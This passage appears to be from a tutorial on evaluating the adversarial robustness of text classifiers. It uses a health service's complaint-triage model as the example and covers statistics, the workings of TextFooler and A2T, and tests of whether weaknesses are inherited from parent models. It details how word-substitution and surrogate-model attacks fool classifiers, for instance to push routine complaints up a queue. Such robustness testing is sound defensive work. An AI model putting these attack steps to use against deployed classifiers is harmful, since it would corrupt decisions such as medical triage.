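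The service should therefore train several pairs of models, using the same seed and draw of complaints within each pair. Suppose the transferred model's attack success rate minus its partner's is +8, +2, +11, −3 and +7 points in five pairs. The average difference is 5 points, whereas the first pair alone would have suggested 8. The standard deviation is 5.5, so the standard error is 5.5/√5, or about 2.5. With only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the average, from about −2 to +12 points.

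The service could vary the training complaints by drawing 480 of its 600 for each pair. These draws overlap heavily, so the results would vary less than they would with entirely new complaints. Testing every pair on the same 200 complaints also does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only those 200, so ten training runs are not equivalent to a test on 2,000 complaints.

The service can check its procedure by comparing two directly trained models that differ only in their random seeds. If two such models often differ by 8 points in attack success rate, an 8-point gap between a direct and a transferred model is weak evidence that transfer changed robustness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test on two samples from the same model, where no true effect exists.

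Published results don't always show how many runs they come from. Luo, Guo and colleagues averaged results over three seeds, but all eight accuracies in their adversarial test are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be for single runs on 200 texts. Averages of three runs would often not be multiples of 0.5%. The 13-review difference is therefore probably between one trained COBE model and one trained BERT-CE model.

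### Several attacks and several versions of each text

If the service tries ten independent attacks on two equally robust models, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% threshold is about 40%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. The service sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With four attacks and p-values of 0.008, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, 0.008 passes because it is below 0.0125, but 0.02 fails because it is above 0.0167. Only one difference counts as significant, although three of the p-values are below 0.05.

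Such corrections matter even for very large tests. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant before correcting for all 36 possible pairs, but not after.

The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the service makes, including those it leaves out of its report. To lose less statistical power, the service can name one main attack before seeing any results. It can also combine the attacks, counting the model as right on a complaint only if its answer stays right under every attack. This leaves a single comparison and gives a closer estimate of worst-case accuracy.

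Altered versions of the same complaint don't count as separate test texts. Suppose the service makes five paraphrases of each of its 200 complaints, and results for paraphrases of the same complaint have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 paraphrases are then about as informative as 333 independent texts (1,000/(1 + 4 × 0.5)). Miller found that standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times as large as naive ones. A bootstrap can account for it by resampling whole complaints with all their paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with questions.

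A single statistical model can handle complaints, training runs and attacks together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, use generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each test item is and how much each source of variation contributes. For the health service, the model might be

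$$\log\frac{P(\text{flipped})}{1 - P(\text{flipped})} = \alpha_{\text{attack}} + \beta\,t + u_{\text{complaint}} + v_{\text{run}},$$

where $t$ is 1 for a transferred model and 0 for a direct one. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow some complaints and some training runs to be more fragile than others, and $\beta$ is the effect of transfer. Estimating $v$ well takes more than two or three runs.

### What 100 complaints can show

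If the service's model correctly classifies 80 of 100 test complaints, only those 80 can be used to measure attack success. If the attack flips 32 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 30% to 51%. A comparison of two models would reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more, or perhaps 18 with a paired analysis of the same texts.

Eighty complaints are enough for some decisions. One valid perturbation that makes the model classify an urgent complaint as routine proves that the weakness exists, whatever the size of the test. If the attack flips 70 of the 80, the true rate for similar complaints is probably between 78% and 93%, which is enough to show that the model has a serious problem. If it flips none, the rate for that attack is probably below 5%, although a better attack might flip more.

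With so few complaints, a non-significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally robust. The service should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 10 points of attack success, and call the models equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10. Even with 200 complaints, the paired interval of −1 to +17 extends past +10, so the service can't call the models equivalent. If it must choose a model before it can label more complaints, it can compare the probable consequences of each choice, but it should keep the rejected model and repeat the comparison as it gets more labelled complaints.

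## Generating test perturbations for a specialised domain or a small language

The attack success rates in the health service's comparison depend on the software that alters the complaints as well as on the classifiers. Researchers built most of this software for everyday English, which has large dictionaries and well-tested language models. Parts of it can fail on medical or Welsh complaints without an error message, and the service could mistake the failure for a property of its classifier.

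### TextFooler on one complaint

Take again the complaint "My father has been short of breath since his operation on Monday and nobody has rung us back." Suppose the classifier gives "urgent" a confidence score of 0.88 and "routine" 0.12. TextFooler deletes each of the 18 words in turn and runs the classifier on what remains. Let $X_{\setminus i}$ be the text without word $i$, $Y$ the original label and $F_Y$ the score for that label. The importance of word $i$ is

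$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i}).$$

If the deletion changes the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's score. With invented scores, the ranking might begin like this:

| Word deleted | Score for "urgent" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| breath | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| short | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| operation | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| father | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Deleting "breath" lowers the score for "urgent" by 0.47 and raises the score for "routine" by 0.47, a total change of 0.94. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from its list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar, and works through the remaining words from the largest change to the smallest.

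For "breath", it looks up the 50 nearest words in a public set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. This set was adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A candidate needs a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Suppose this yields "breathing", "air", "gasp" and "inhale". The part-of-speech filter removes "inhale", a verb. The sentence filter puts each remaining candidate into the complaint and compares the new version with the old using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose model that turns a sentence into a vector. Suppose "gasp" falls below the similarity threshold.

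The classifier then scores the two remaining candidates. "Short of breathing" lowers the score for "urgent" to 0.71 and "short of air" lowers it to 0.58. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "air", which lowered the score more, and moves on to the next word. All the substitutes for "short", such as "brief", fail the sentence filter. For "operation", "surgery" lowers the score to 0.53 and "procedure" lowers it to 0.46, which flips the label to "routine". The search stops with "My father has been short of air since his procedure on Monday and nobody has rung us back." If several substitutes had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one that kept the sentence most similar to the original. The search took 23 queries: one for the original, 18 for the deletions and four for the candidates.

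Ranking the words makes a large difference. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in short film reviews but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked search. Trying every combination isn't practical, because with five substitutes for each of its 18 words, the complaint would have $6^{18} - 1$ altered versions, or about 100 trillion.

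A more thorough search than TextFooler's succeeds slightly more often. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) combined TextFooler's filters with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the most promising altered texts. The attack success rate rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, but the average number of queries rose from 77 to about 3,200.

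Anyone who runs TextFooler should record its settings, because published accounts of them differ. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between swapped words, while Morris and colleagues describe TextFooler as using 0.5. Jin and colleagues also describe comparing each candidate sentence with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version altered so far. Software that follows the pseudocode could let a complaint's meaning drift over several small changes.

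### What A2T changes

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to be fast enough to run repeatedly during training. Instead of deleting words, it calculates how strongly the loss $L$ would respond to a small change in each word's vector $e_i$:

$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Ranking every word in the text this way takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas deletion takes a separate run for each word. The calculation requires the model's weights.

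A2T takes its substitutes from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler and checks their part of speech. For sentence similarity, it uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs about a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB film reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268 seconds. TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for most of the difference. At those speeds, 200 texts of similar length would take A2T about 20 minutes and TextFooler about an hour.

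Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's fairly low success rates to strict filters. These filters may also explain why A2T succeeded much less often than TextFooler in Turbal and colleagues' experiment, even though A2T had access to the models' weights.

A variant called A2T-MLM hides a word and has BERT fill the gap. BERT's suggestions usually fit the context but may change the meaning. In "My father is feeling ___ today", both "better" and "worse" fit.

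### Typos, back-translation and paraphrase

A character attack needs no dictionary. The software swaps, deletes or inserts letters in the most important words until the model no longer recognises them, although a reader can still correct them. Designing the attack still takes some knowledge of the language, because changing a letter sometimes produces another real word. In Welsh, "ei dad" means "his father" and "ei thad" means "her father", so an edit at the start of the word can change whose father is meant.

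Back-translation rewrites a whole sentence by translating it into another language and back. It usually gives one new version for each intermediate language, so an attacker has few candidates to search. A poor translator may drop a detail such as "since his operation" from a patient's complaint, while a good one may return the complaint unchanged.

A paraphrasing model rewrites the sentence directly, and large language models can now do this in many languages. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models that work together. It contrasts its two automated pipelines, which adapt their perturbations, with earlier fixed methods such as inserting typos or paraphrasing blindly. The health service could instruct a language model to write ten versions of each complaint, keeping every symptom, date and request. Unlike a word list, the model can treat "short of breath" as one phrase. Since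 complaints contain medical information, the service would probably have to run the model on its own machines.

### Where thin resources break an attack

Manafi and Krishnaswamy considered taking substitute words for their perturbations from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, but found no version for Aragonese and only small or incomplete ones for several other languages. They used the nearest words instead, but these could change the meaning. In their English examples, the closest available substitute for "defeated" was "won" with MBERT, and the closest for "hijackers" was "males" with XLM-R.

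A purpose-made dictionary can supply some of the synonyms needed for test perturbations. *IndicDetect* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, replaces words at random with synonyms from a dictionary for each language. It matches whole words, so it probably misses inflected forms that the dictionary doesn't list.

In a specialised domain, synonyms exist but may fit the wrong sense of a word. For example, a general thesaurus may offer "tantrum" for "fit", which would turn the urgent complaint "My son had a fit last night and the clinic hasn't rung back" into a routine one. Both words are nouns, so a part-of-speech check would allow the swap. A good classifier should change its answer, but TextFooler would count that change as a successful attack. General word vectors may also have no entry for "dyspnoea", the clinical term for breathlessness, so the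 attack would not replace it.

The sentence filter may not catch "tantrum", because the rest of the complaint is identical. Jin and colleagues found that in classification tasks, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in the similarity score. The score may therefore reflect how much of a text changed more than whether its meaning changed, and changing one word in a 200-word complaint would barely affect it. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) also tests BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, and reports that it outperforms sentence encoders on a set of deliberately deceptive paraphrases. But BERTScore also relies on a language model, which may not capture the medical sense of "fit".

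Tokenisers can also cause problems, because they divide text into pieces from a fixed list and might split a word like "dyspnoea" into three. A2T scores a split word by averaging the scores of its pieces. If those are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the word scores 0.4 and ranks below an ordinary word that scores 0.5, even though one of its pieces affects the output most. Scoring a word by deleting all of it avoids this. Attacks that hide a word and fill the gap often propose a single token, so they can't suggest any word that the tokeniser splits, which may rule out much of the vocabulary in a small language.

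### Weak generators and loose filters

A generator that can't replace the important words makes a fragile model look robust. Suppose, as before, that an attack with good substitutes would flip 64 of 160 correct answers, or 40%. If 40 of those flips depend on replacing medical terms that the word vectors don't cover, an attack that uses those vectors flips only the other 24, and the measured success rate is 15%.

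Such gaps could also distort the comparison between the transferred and directly trained models. The transferred model may rely more on everyday words that it learned from reviews, such as "hurt" and "dangerous", while the directly trained model relies on clinical terms. A general word list covers everyday words much better, so the attack would expose more weaknesses in the transferred model even if the two were equally fragile.

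A loose filter, by contrast, counts texts whose meaning has changed as successful attacks. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's thresholds until human readers on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the altered texts kept their meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and used a grammar checker to reject texts with new errors. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

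Morris and colleagues then removed one filter at a time. Without the word filter, the attack success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Without the sentence filter, it rose to between 23% and 45%. Removing the grammar checker raised it by less than 2 points. This suggests that the health service should put most of its effort into the list of substitutes.

A filter can also be too strict. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) warns that a strict filter may miss many good candidates, which would again make a model look robust. The service can't copy a threshold from another encoder, since 0.98 on one doesn't mean the same as 0.98 on another. It could write 50 pairs of complaints that differ slightly but share a label, and 50 pairs that don't share one, such as a pair that swaps "fit" for "tantrum", then look for a threshold that separates the two sets. If no threshold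 does, the filter is of little use, and staff will have to rely on the substitute list and on reading the results.

### The attack success rates for Bangla

*destroR* introduces three attacks on classifiers that label texts as positive, negative or neutral in Bangla, a language with more than 230 million speakers. One paraphrases the text with BanglaT5, a Bangla language model, and another uses versions of BanglaT5 to translate it into English and back. The third, "one-hot word swap", ranks words by the effect of deleting them, masks the important ones and uses XLM-R to fill the gaps.

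The paper first tests its own three attacks on one BanglaBERT classifier, using texts from the dataset the classifier was trained on and from another dataset. The benchmark then adds TextFooler and BAE, an English attack that also hides words and fills the gaps, but with BERT. It runs all five attacks on five pretrained models, each fine-tuned on four datasets of 1,957 to 35,266 texts, mostly from social media.

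| Attack | Success against one ordinary BanglaBERT, on two datasets | Average success against five models after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12.8% and 13.4% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 13.9% and 17.8% | 21.5% |
| One-hot word swap | 25.6% and 30.5% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | not reported | 32.1% |
| BAE | not reported | 54.2% |

BAE's 54.2% is its success rate against models that had already undergone adversarial training, not against ordinary Bangla classifiers, though the abstract doesn't mention this. Comparing the two columns doesn't show how much the training helped, because they cover different models and datasets. Some of the figures for the ordinary model also come from few texts. The 13.9% for back-translation is 10 successes in 72, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 8% to 24%.

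BAE and one-hot word swap both hide words and fill the gaps, but against the same models BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time and the word swap 0.2%. A developer who used only the word swap would have concluded that these models were almost impossible to fool. *destroR* attributes the low rate to XLM-R's suggestions, which rarely changed the label while remaining valid, and proposes using a model trained on Bangla instead. Adversarial training may also have contributed, since the word swap was the most successful of the three new attacks against the ordinary model. Filtering is another possible cause. The paper requires a minimum similarity of 0.7 on LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, but its published pseudocode contains no such check.

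BAE's high rate may partly reflect changes in meaning. *destroR* acknowledges as limitations that no human readers checked the altered texts and that LaBSE tends to overrate the similarity of very short Bangla texts. In one example, back-translation turned a phrase meaning roughly "in a word, extraordinary" into "it's unbelievable", and the model's answer changed from positive to neutral. The paper treats the meaning as unchanged, but a person who read only the new version might well be unsure whether it was positive.

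### Fixed texts or a fresh search

A fixed set of altered complaints is convenient because staff have to check each text only once and can use the same set to test every model. But, as with AdvGLUE, texts altered to fool other models may be a poor test of the model being evaluated. Jin and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool two older kinds of network, then gave them to BERT, which labelled 88% to 90% of them correctly. When they used TextFooler to attack BERT directly, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 13.6%.

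The service can use fixed texts for random typos and paraphrases, as long as it writes them without using either classifier. It must search again for each classifier when the typos and synonyms are chosen to cause misclassification.

Combining the attacks matters because they often cause errors on different complaints. Suppose typos found by search flip 50 of 160 correct answers, synonyms flip 45 and paraphrases flip 30. If 80 answers flip under at least one attack, the combined success rate is 50%, compared with 31% for typos alone. Adding an attack can raise the combined rate but never lower it, so both models must be tested with the same set of attacks.

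### How many queries to allow

An attack can look harmless because it ran out of queries. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler made an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review and succeeded against BERT 85% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) limited TextFooler to 100 queries in *SEP-Attack*, and its success rate on IMDB was 7.1%. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler would have reached the limit on most reviews before it finished ranking their words by importance. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes ways to find the important words with fewer queries, with the largest reductions expected on long texts.

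SEP-Attack avoids most queries to the target model by searching on stand-in models. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues used four other classifiers trained for the same task and combined their scores using several weightings. They replaced more words than their limit allowed, then restored the original words that mattered least. They preferred the resulting texts that still fooled the stand-ins after further small changes, and tried the best ten on BERT.

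With those ten queries, SEP-Attack succeeded on 99.1% of IMDB reviews and 70.2% of short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 47.1% of the short film reviews with 100 queries. SEP-Attack also worked on prompted language models, succeeding on 65.0% of Yelp reviews against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. However, the main experiments include no human check that the altered reviews kept their labels. An outsider would also need stand-ins that can recognise urgent complaints, and these are hard to build without labelled complaints.

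Some attackers see only the final label, such as a claims firm that learns whether its complaint went to the front of the queue. *LBA* (2026) searches for synonyms in this setting with a small query budget. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) collect the victim model's labels for 50 texts, group the texts by content and label, and train a stand-in model on the groups. They then make one query for each altered text and report success rates of up to 82.7% on ordinary classification tasks, so hiding confidence scores may offer only limited protection.

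When the service tests its own classifier, a query uses only computing time. The service can allow 2,000 queries per complaint and record the query at which each answer flips. From the same run, it can count how many complaints TextFooler would have flipped with a limit of 100 or 500 queries.

### A minimum suite for the complaint classifier

The service should start by writing its own list of substitutes. It can run the deletion ranking on its 600 training complaints, collect the roughly 150 words that rank highest for either classifier, and ask staff to write substitutes for each medical sense. For "fit", they would list "seizure" and "convulsion", but not "tantrum". For complaints in Welsh, they would also have to list the common inflected forms.

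| Part | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random typos | Five fixed versions of each complaint, the same for every model | Measures the effect of honest mistakes |
| Searched typos | Try letter swaps, deletions and insertions in the five most important words, changing at most two words | Needs no synonym list, and comparison with random typos shows how much an adversary adds |
| Searched synonyms | TextFooler with the staff's list, a threshold chosen on complaints and up to 2,000 queries | Tests reliance on particular words without mixing up medical senses |
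| Paraphrases | Ten fixed versions of each complaint from a language model that the service runs itself | Changes the sentence structure, which typos and synonyms leave almost intact |
| Weak classifier | Run the same searches on a simple classifier that only counts words | If the searches rarely fool even this one, the generator is probably too weak |
| Edits that should change the label | Fifty pairs such as "fit" and "tantrum" | Exposes a model that resists attack only because it ignores meaning |

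The last part is necessary because a classifier that labels every complaint urgent has an attack success rate of zero. Staff must also read the altered complaints that change a model's prediction before counting them as errors.

The synonym search is a sensible main attack because it is closest to the published experiments on transfer. If the service trains ten or more models, it can save time by ranking words with A2T's gradients. For each model, the service should report how many of the five most important words in a complaint had at least one substitute that passed the filters. If the average is four for the transferred model and two for the direct one, the service should extend the list and repeat the attack before comparing the two models' success rates.

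## Testing whether weaknesses come from the parent model

Suppose the transferred complaint classifier changes a complaint's label to routine when "short of air" replaces "short of breath". It may have inherited this weakness from the review-trained parent or learned it from the 600 complaints, or perhaps almost any classifier would make the same mistake.

One claim is that the transferred model fails on the same texts as its parent because it started from the parent's weights. A separate claim is that an attacker who holds the public parent, or labelled texts from a similar domain, can fool the target model without querying it. The second claim can be true when the first is false, since a text that fools every classifier will fool this one too. The health service could remove an inherited weakness by choosing a different parent, but not a weakness that every classifier has.

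### Ten pairs from Hugging Face

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, looked for inherited weaknesses in models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 65% of the 45,688 text classifiers they collected had an identifiable parent. The ten most popular parents accounted for 31% of the reuse, so a weakness passed on by one of them could spread widely.

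They attacked 20 of these classifiers, including ten parent–child pairs. The six attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which swap synonyms; HotFlip and TextBugger, which mostly edit characters; SCPN, which paraphrases; and a generative network that writes similar texts. The average success rate was 52.7%, with individual models ranging from 30% to 78%. The child had a higher rate than its parent in the eight pairs of BERT-type models, by 16.84 points on average, but a lower rate in the two pairs built on Electra. The abstract gives an average rise of 12.6, which is probably the figure for all ten pairs.

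To test for inherited weaknesses, Qin and colleagues took the texts on which an attack had succeeded against the parent and counted those on which an attack also succeeded against the child. They report this rate as 78.57% in the results section and 71.3% in the introduction. They don't make clear whether they gave the child the same altered texts or ran a new attack on the same originals. Only the first method would measure adversarial transferability, since the second would show that both models are vulnerable on the same originals, perhaps to different edits.

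The Electra result is interesting because Electra is pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced, which resembles spotting an attack. If the type of model made no difference, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the two falls were in the two Electra pairs. But Qin and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the Electra pairs also differ from the rest in their tasks. One pair detects suicidal posts and the other handles Malay and English.

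### Errors that no attack caused

Every attack started from English reviews, 100 from each of four collections. Judging by the models' names, developers built only one of the ten pairs for English reviews. One child model detects harassment in Spanish tweets, another classifies sentiment in Japanese, and a third sorts financial text by environmental, social and governance topics.

A favourable English film review has no obvious correct label when the model reading it is a Spanish harassment detector. Someone has to decide which of the detector's classes counts as "positive", and Qin and colleagues do not explain how they did so. The two largest rises in attack success came from pairs whose tasks seem to differ. The rate rose by over 30 points for the child that went from English hate speech to Spanish harassment, and by over 35 for the one that went from financial sentiment to governance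 topics. These children may simply have been worse at labelling reviews.

The definition of success makes this problem worse. Qin and colleagues counted any wrong prediction on an altered text as a success, and did not say that the model had to have labelled the original correctly. Suppose a parent and child both answer "positive" to everything, and half of the reviews are negative. Both models are wrong on the same half of the altered texts, so each has an attack success rate of 50% and the carry-over rate is 100%, even though the alterations changed no predictions.

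An average success rate of 52.7% is close to what guessing between two classes would produce, though the real models were surely better than guessing. The reviews came from the collections' training sets, so some models may also have seen these texts during training, which would affect their results in a different way.

### How often models without a shared parent fail together

A carry-over rate means little without a base rate, which is how often the same kind of text fools a model that has no connection to the parent. In one comparison, Qin and colleagues found that attacks on the children succeeded 58.24% of the time on average, and that the rate was about 20 points higher for texts that had already worked against the parent. They conclude that knowing the parent's weaknesses helps an attacker.

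But texts that fool one model may be easy to attack whichever model reads them. Suppose half of all reviews are easy, so that an attack on them succeeds against 93% of models, and half are hard, with a rate of 23%. The average success rate is 58%. Among texts that fooled one model, about 80% are easy, so the chance that such a text also fools a second, unrelated model is

$$0.80 \times 0.93 + 0.20 \times 0.23 \approx 0.79.$$

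These invented rates reproduce both of the published averages with no inheritance at all.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, controlled more carefully for base rates, because some targets are easier to fool with any text. They trained 63 models on news topics and on film reviews, used each model to attack 1,000 test texts, and tried 500 of the successful altered texts on the other models. For each target, they also trained a second copy with the same settings and a new random start, and measured how often texts made on one copy fooled the other. They subtracted this rate when judging which differences between models matter.

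The table shows some of the PWWS rates on news topics, before subtraction. LSTMs and CNNs are older kinds of network, and the BERT group also includes RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Texts made on | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled CNNs | Fooled BERT-type models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNNs | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type models | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts made on BERT-type models fooled other BERT-type models 39.6% of the time, about twice as often as texts made on LSTMs did. Most of the BERT-type pairs had different pretrained parents, so inheritance can't be the main cause of this 21-point gap. A researcher who compared a BERT parent with an LSTM could easily mistake the gap for an inherited weakness.

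The most important difference was tokenisation, which is whether a model reads characters, pieces of words or whole words. When PWWS was used to attack models on news topics, changing the tokenisation moved the rate 28.6 points from the base rate, while changing the type of network moved it 19.7 points. When the attack was a genetic algorithm, the two effects were only 3.0 and 1.8 points. Yuan and colleagues also found edits that fooled all 63 models, a weakness that any parent and child would share. One such edit changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" and "keep" to "preserve" in a news item.

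The base rate of transfer can be high even under an ordinary attack. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) trained two models on the same Amazon reviews and tested adversarial texts made against one model on the other. The share that fooled the second model was 41% for TextFooler, 47% for TextBugger and 58% for PWWS. Neither model was the other's parent, though they may have started from the same pretrained model.

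### Image networks with and without a shared parent

The most direct evidence that models inherit weaknesses from a parent model comes from image classifiers. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained one network on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and others on 74 digits from the USPS collection. They altered USPS test images to fool the MNIST network, then tested three kinds of USPS network on them. They used only images that the USPS network under attack had labelled correctly before the change, and they did not query that network to make the alterations.

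| How the USPS network began | Accuracy on images made to fool the MNIST network |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Over 80% |
| The same third network as the MNIST network | 70.59% |
| The MNIST network itself | 17.53% |

These results are for the largest perturbation. Every row used the same training data for the attacking network and the same training data for the target, so the shared weights are by far the most likely cause of the difference. The difference may be unusually large, though, because training on 74 images probably leaves a network close to its parent. But when two networks for other kinds of digits both started from one trained on MNIST, they did not share weaknesses more than independent networks did, by a measure that adjusts for how easily the target can be fooled directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because MNIST's handwritten digits were too unlike the others.

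Fine-tuning also seemed to make networks more robust to direct attack. A network fine-tuned from house numbers to MNIST had 84.96% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 50.86% for one trained from scratch. But the attack took only a single step along the gradient, which is a weak search. In the MNIST-to-USPS case, images made on the parent lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy more than images made on the fine-tuned network. Both sets had the same limit on the size of the change, so the direct attack must have missed perturbations that work. The health service should therefore include parent-made texts among its attacks on the transferred model, even if it isn't interested in where the weaknesses come from.

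### What an attacker gains from a public parent

Besides their article-length attack, Pal and Tople designed one that uses the parent's weights. It targeted classifiers built on GloVe word vectors. The attacker sends the classifier single words, records how strongly each one indicates a class, and trains a copy to predict the same scores from the vectors. The attacker then uses the copy to choose which words in a text to replace and which neighbours to replace them with. The attack needs about 1,000 queries to train the copy and none after that.

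How well the copy worked depended on what the classifier had kept from GloVe. For a fake-news detector, after 1,000 queries, its accuracy on the remaining words was:

| Detector's word vectors | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, not from GloVe | 52.5% |
| GloVe, then fine-tuned | 62.4% |
| GloVe, frozen | 89.3% |

An attacker who knows the parent model can therefore predict the child's behaviour much better if the parent's weights are kept frozen in the child. Yet when the attack could replace up to a fifth of the words, it succeeded about 80% of the time against the fine-tuned detector and about 65% of the time against the frozen one. The attacker had learned the scores of the most common words by querying the detector directly, and these scores may have mattered more than the copy's predictions for rarer words.

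Pal and Tople attacked a BERT-based detector of fake articles by adding sentences from a genuine article to 100 fake ones. The additions moved each text's representation in public BERT towards that of the genuine article, and the detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 61%. They did not try the same additions on a detector with a different parent model. Any detector might misclassify an article that is partly genuine, so the result doesn't show that the weakness came from BERT.

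### Borrowing data from a similar domain

An attacker may have no access to the parent model but hold data similar to the target's. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) distinguishes attackers who train a stand-in model on the victim's own dataset, on other data from the same distribution, or on data from a different distribution. A claims firm with retail reviews would be in the last position, where an attack is hardest but requires the least inside knowledge.

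Datta (2022), in *Learn2Weight*, tested such an attack on Amazon reviews, along with a defence that adjusts the target model's weights. The attacker trains a classifier on reviews of one kind of product, alters reviews until it fails, and submits them to a classifier for another kind. In one pairing, a book-review classifier had these accuracies:

| Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered book reviews | 88.0% |
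| Unaltered magazine reviews | 74.5% |
| Magazine reviews altered to fool the attacker's classifier | 39.5% |

The paper's prose and tables disagree about which domains produced which figures. Accuracy fell 48.5 points in total, from 88% on books to 39.5% on altered magazine reviews. The change of subject caused 13.5 points of this fall, which would have occurred without an attacker, and the alterations caused the other 35. If the alterations corrected no errors, they overturned 47% of the classifier's correct answers on magazine reviews. Using the accuracy on books as the baseline would have given 55%, because that figure includes the change of subject.

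Even the lower figure is serious for an attack that makes no queries. It may not apply to the health service, because Datta's attacker altered texts from its own domain. The claims firm has to alter complaints, and a stand-in trained on retail reviews may not work well enough on complaints to identify the words that affect their classification.

### The parent against an unrelated model

The health service can test whether weaknesses come from the parent model by crafting altered complaints on the parent and on an unrelated control model, then running both sets on the transferred model. Given Yuan and colleagues' results, the control should have the same type of network and the same tokeniser as the parent. It should also be about as accurate as the parent on complaints. The conclusions the service can draw depend on what the control shares with the parent.

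| Control model | If parent-made texts succeed more often, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| A separately pretrained BERT, trained on letters to a housing association | Anything inherited, from plain BERT or from the reviews |
| A separately pretrained BERT, trained on the same 12,000 reviews | The parent's weights, beyond what any model would learn from those reviews |
| The same BERT as the parent, trained on the housing letters | The review training |

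The first control suits the basic question. It also needs to classify texts as urgent or routine, so the service must label the letters by the same rules as the reviews. Plain BERT can't serve as the parent in this test until it has a final layer for these two classes, because without one it doesn't produce a classification that an attack could change.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Attack all 800 labelled complaints through the parent, and again through the control, with the same attack and the same limits. Neither model has trained on complaints, so there is no need to hold any back.
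2. Keep the complaints on which both attacks succeeded and both altered versions still deserve the original label. Using the same complaints for both sets prevents one set from containing more of the easy ones.
3. Drop every complaint whose original version the transferred model already gets wrong. With the four-group rotation described earlier, each complaint goes to the transferred model that didn't train on it.
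4. Send both altered versions to that model without any further search, and count the errors.

Suppose 220 complaints survive the second step and the transferred model mislabels 20 of the originals. That leaves 200, with these results:

| | Control-made text fools the model | Control-made text fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-made text fools the model | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Parent-made text fails | 20 | 60 | 80 |
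| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The parent-made texts succeed 60% of the time and the control-made texts 45%. The 15-point difference has a 95% interval of about 7 to 23 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value well below 0.001. If only 40 complaints had remained, with the same proportions in each cell, the p-value would have been about 0.18. The service therefore needs to run the test on all 800 complaints, not just the 200 it first set aside.

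The third step matters too. If the service had kept the 20 complaints that the model mislabelled from the start, and the model had stayed wrong on 18 of them in both versions, the rates would have been 63% and 49%, which are both too high, and the excess would have shrunk to under 14 points.

### What an excess of 15 points shows

In this example, texts made on the parent model fool the transferred model 60% of the time, and texts made on an unrelated model fool it 45% of the time. Reporting only the 60% would greatly exaggerate how much weakness the transferred model inherited. The extra 15 points are evidence of inheritance if the two sets of texts are otherwise equally strong, so the service should check that the texts made on the parent don't change more words than those made on the unrelated model.

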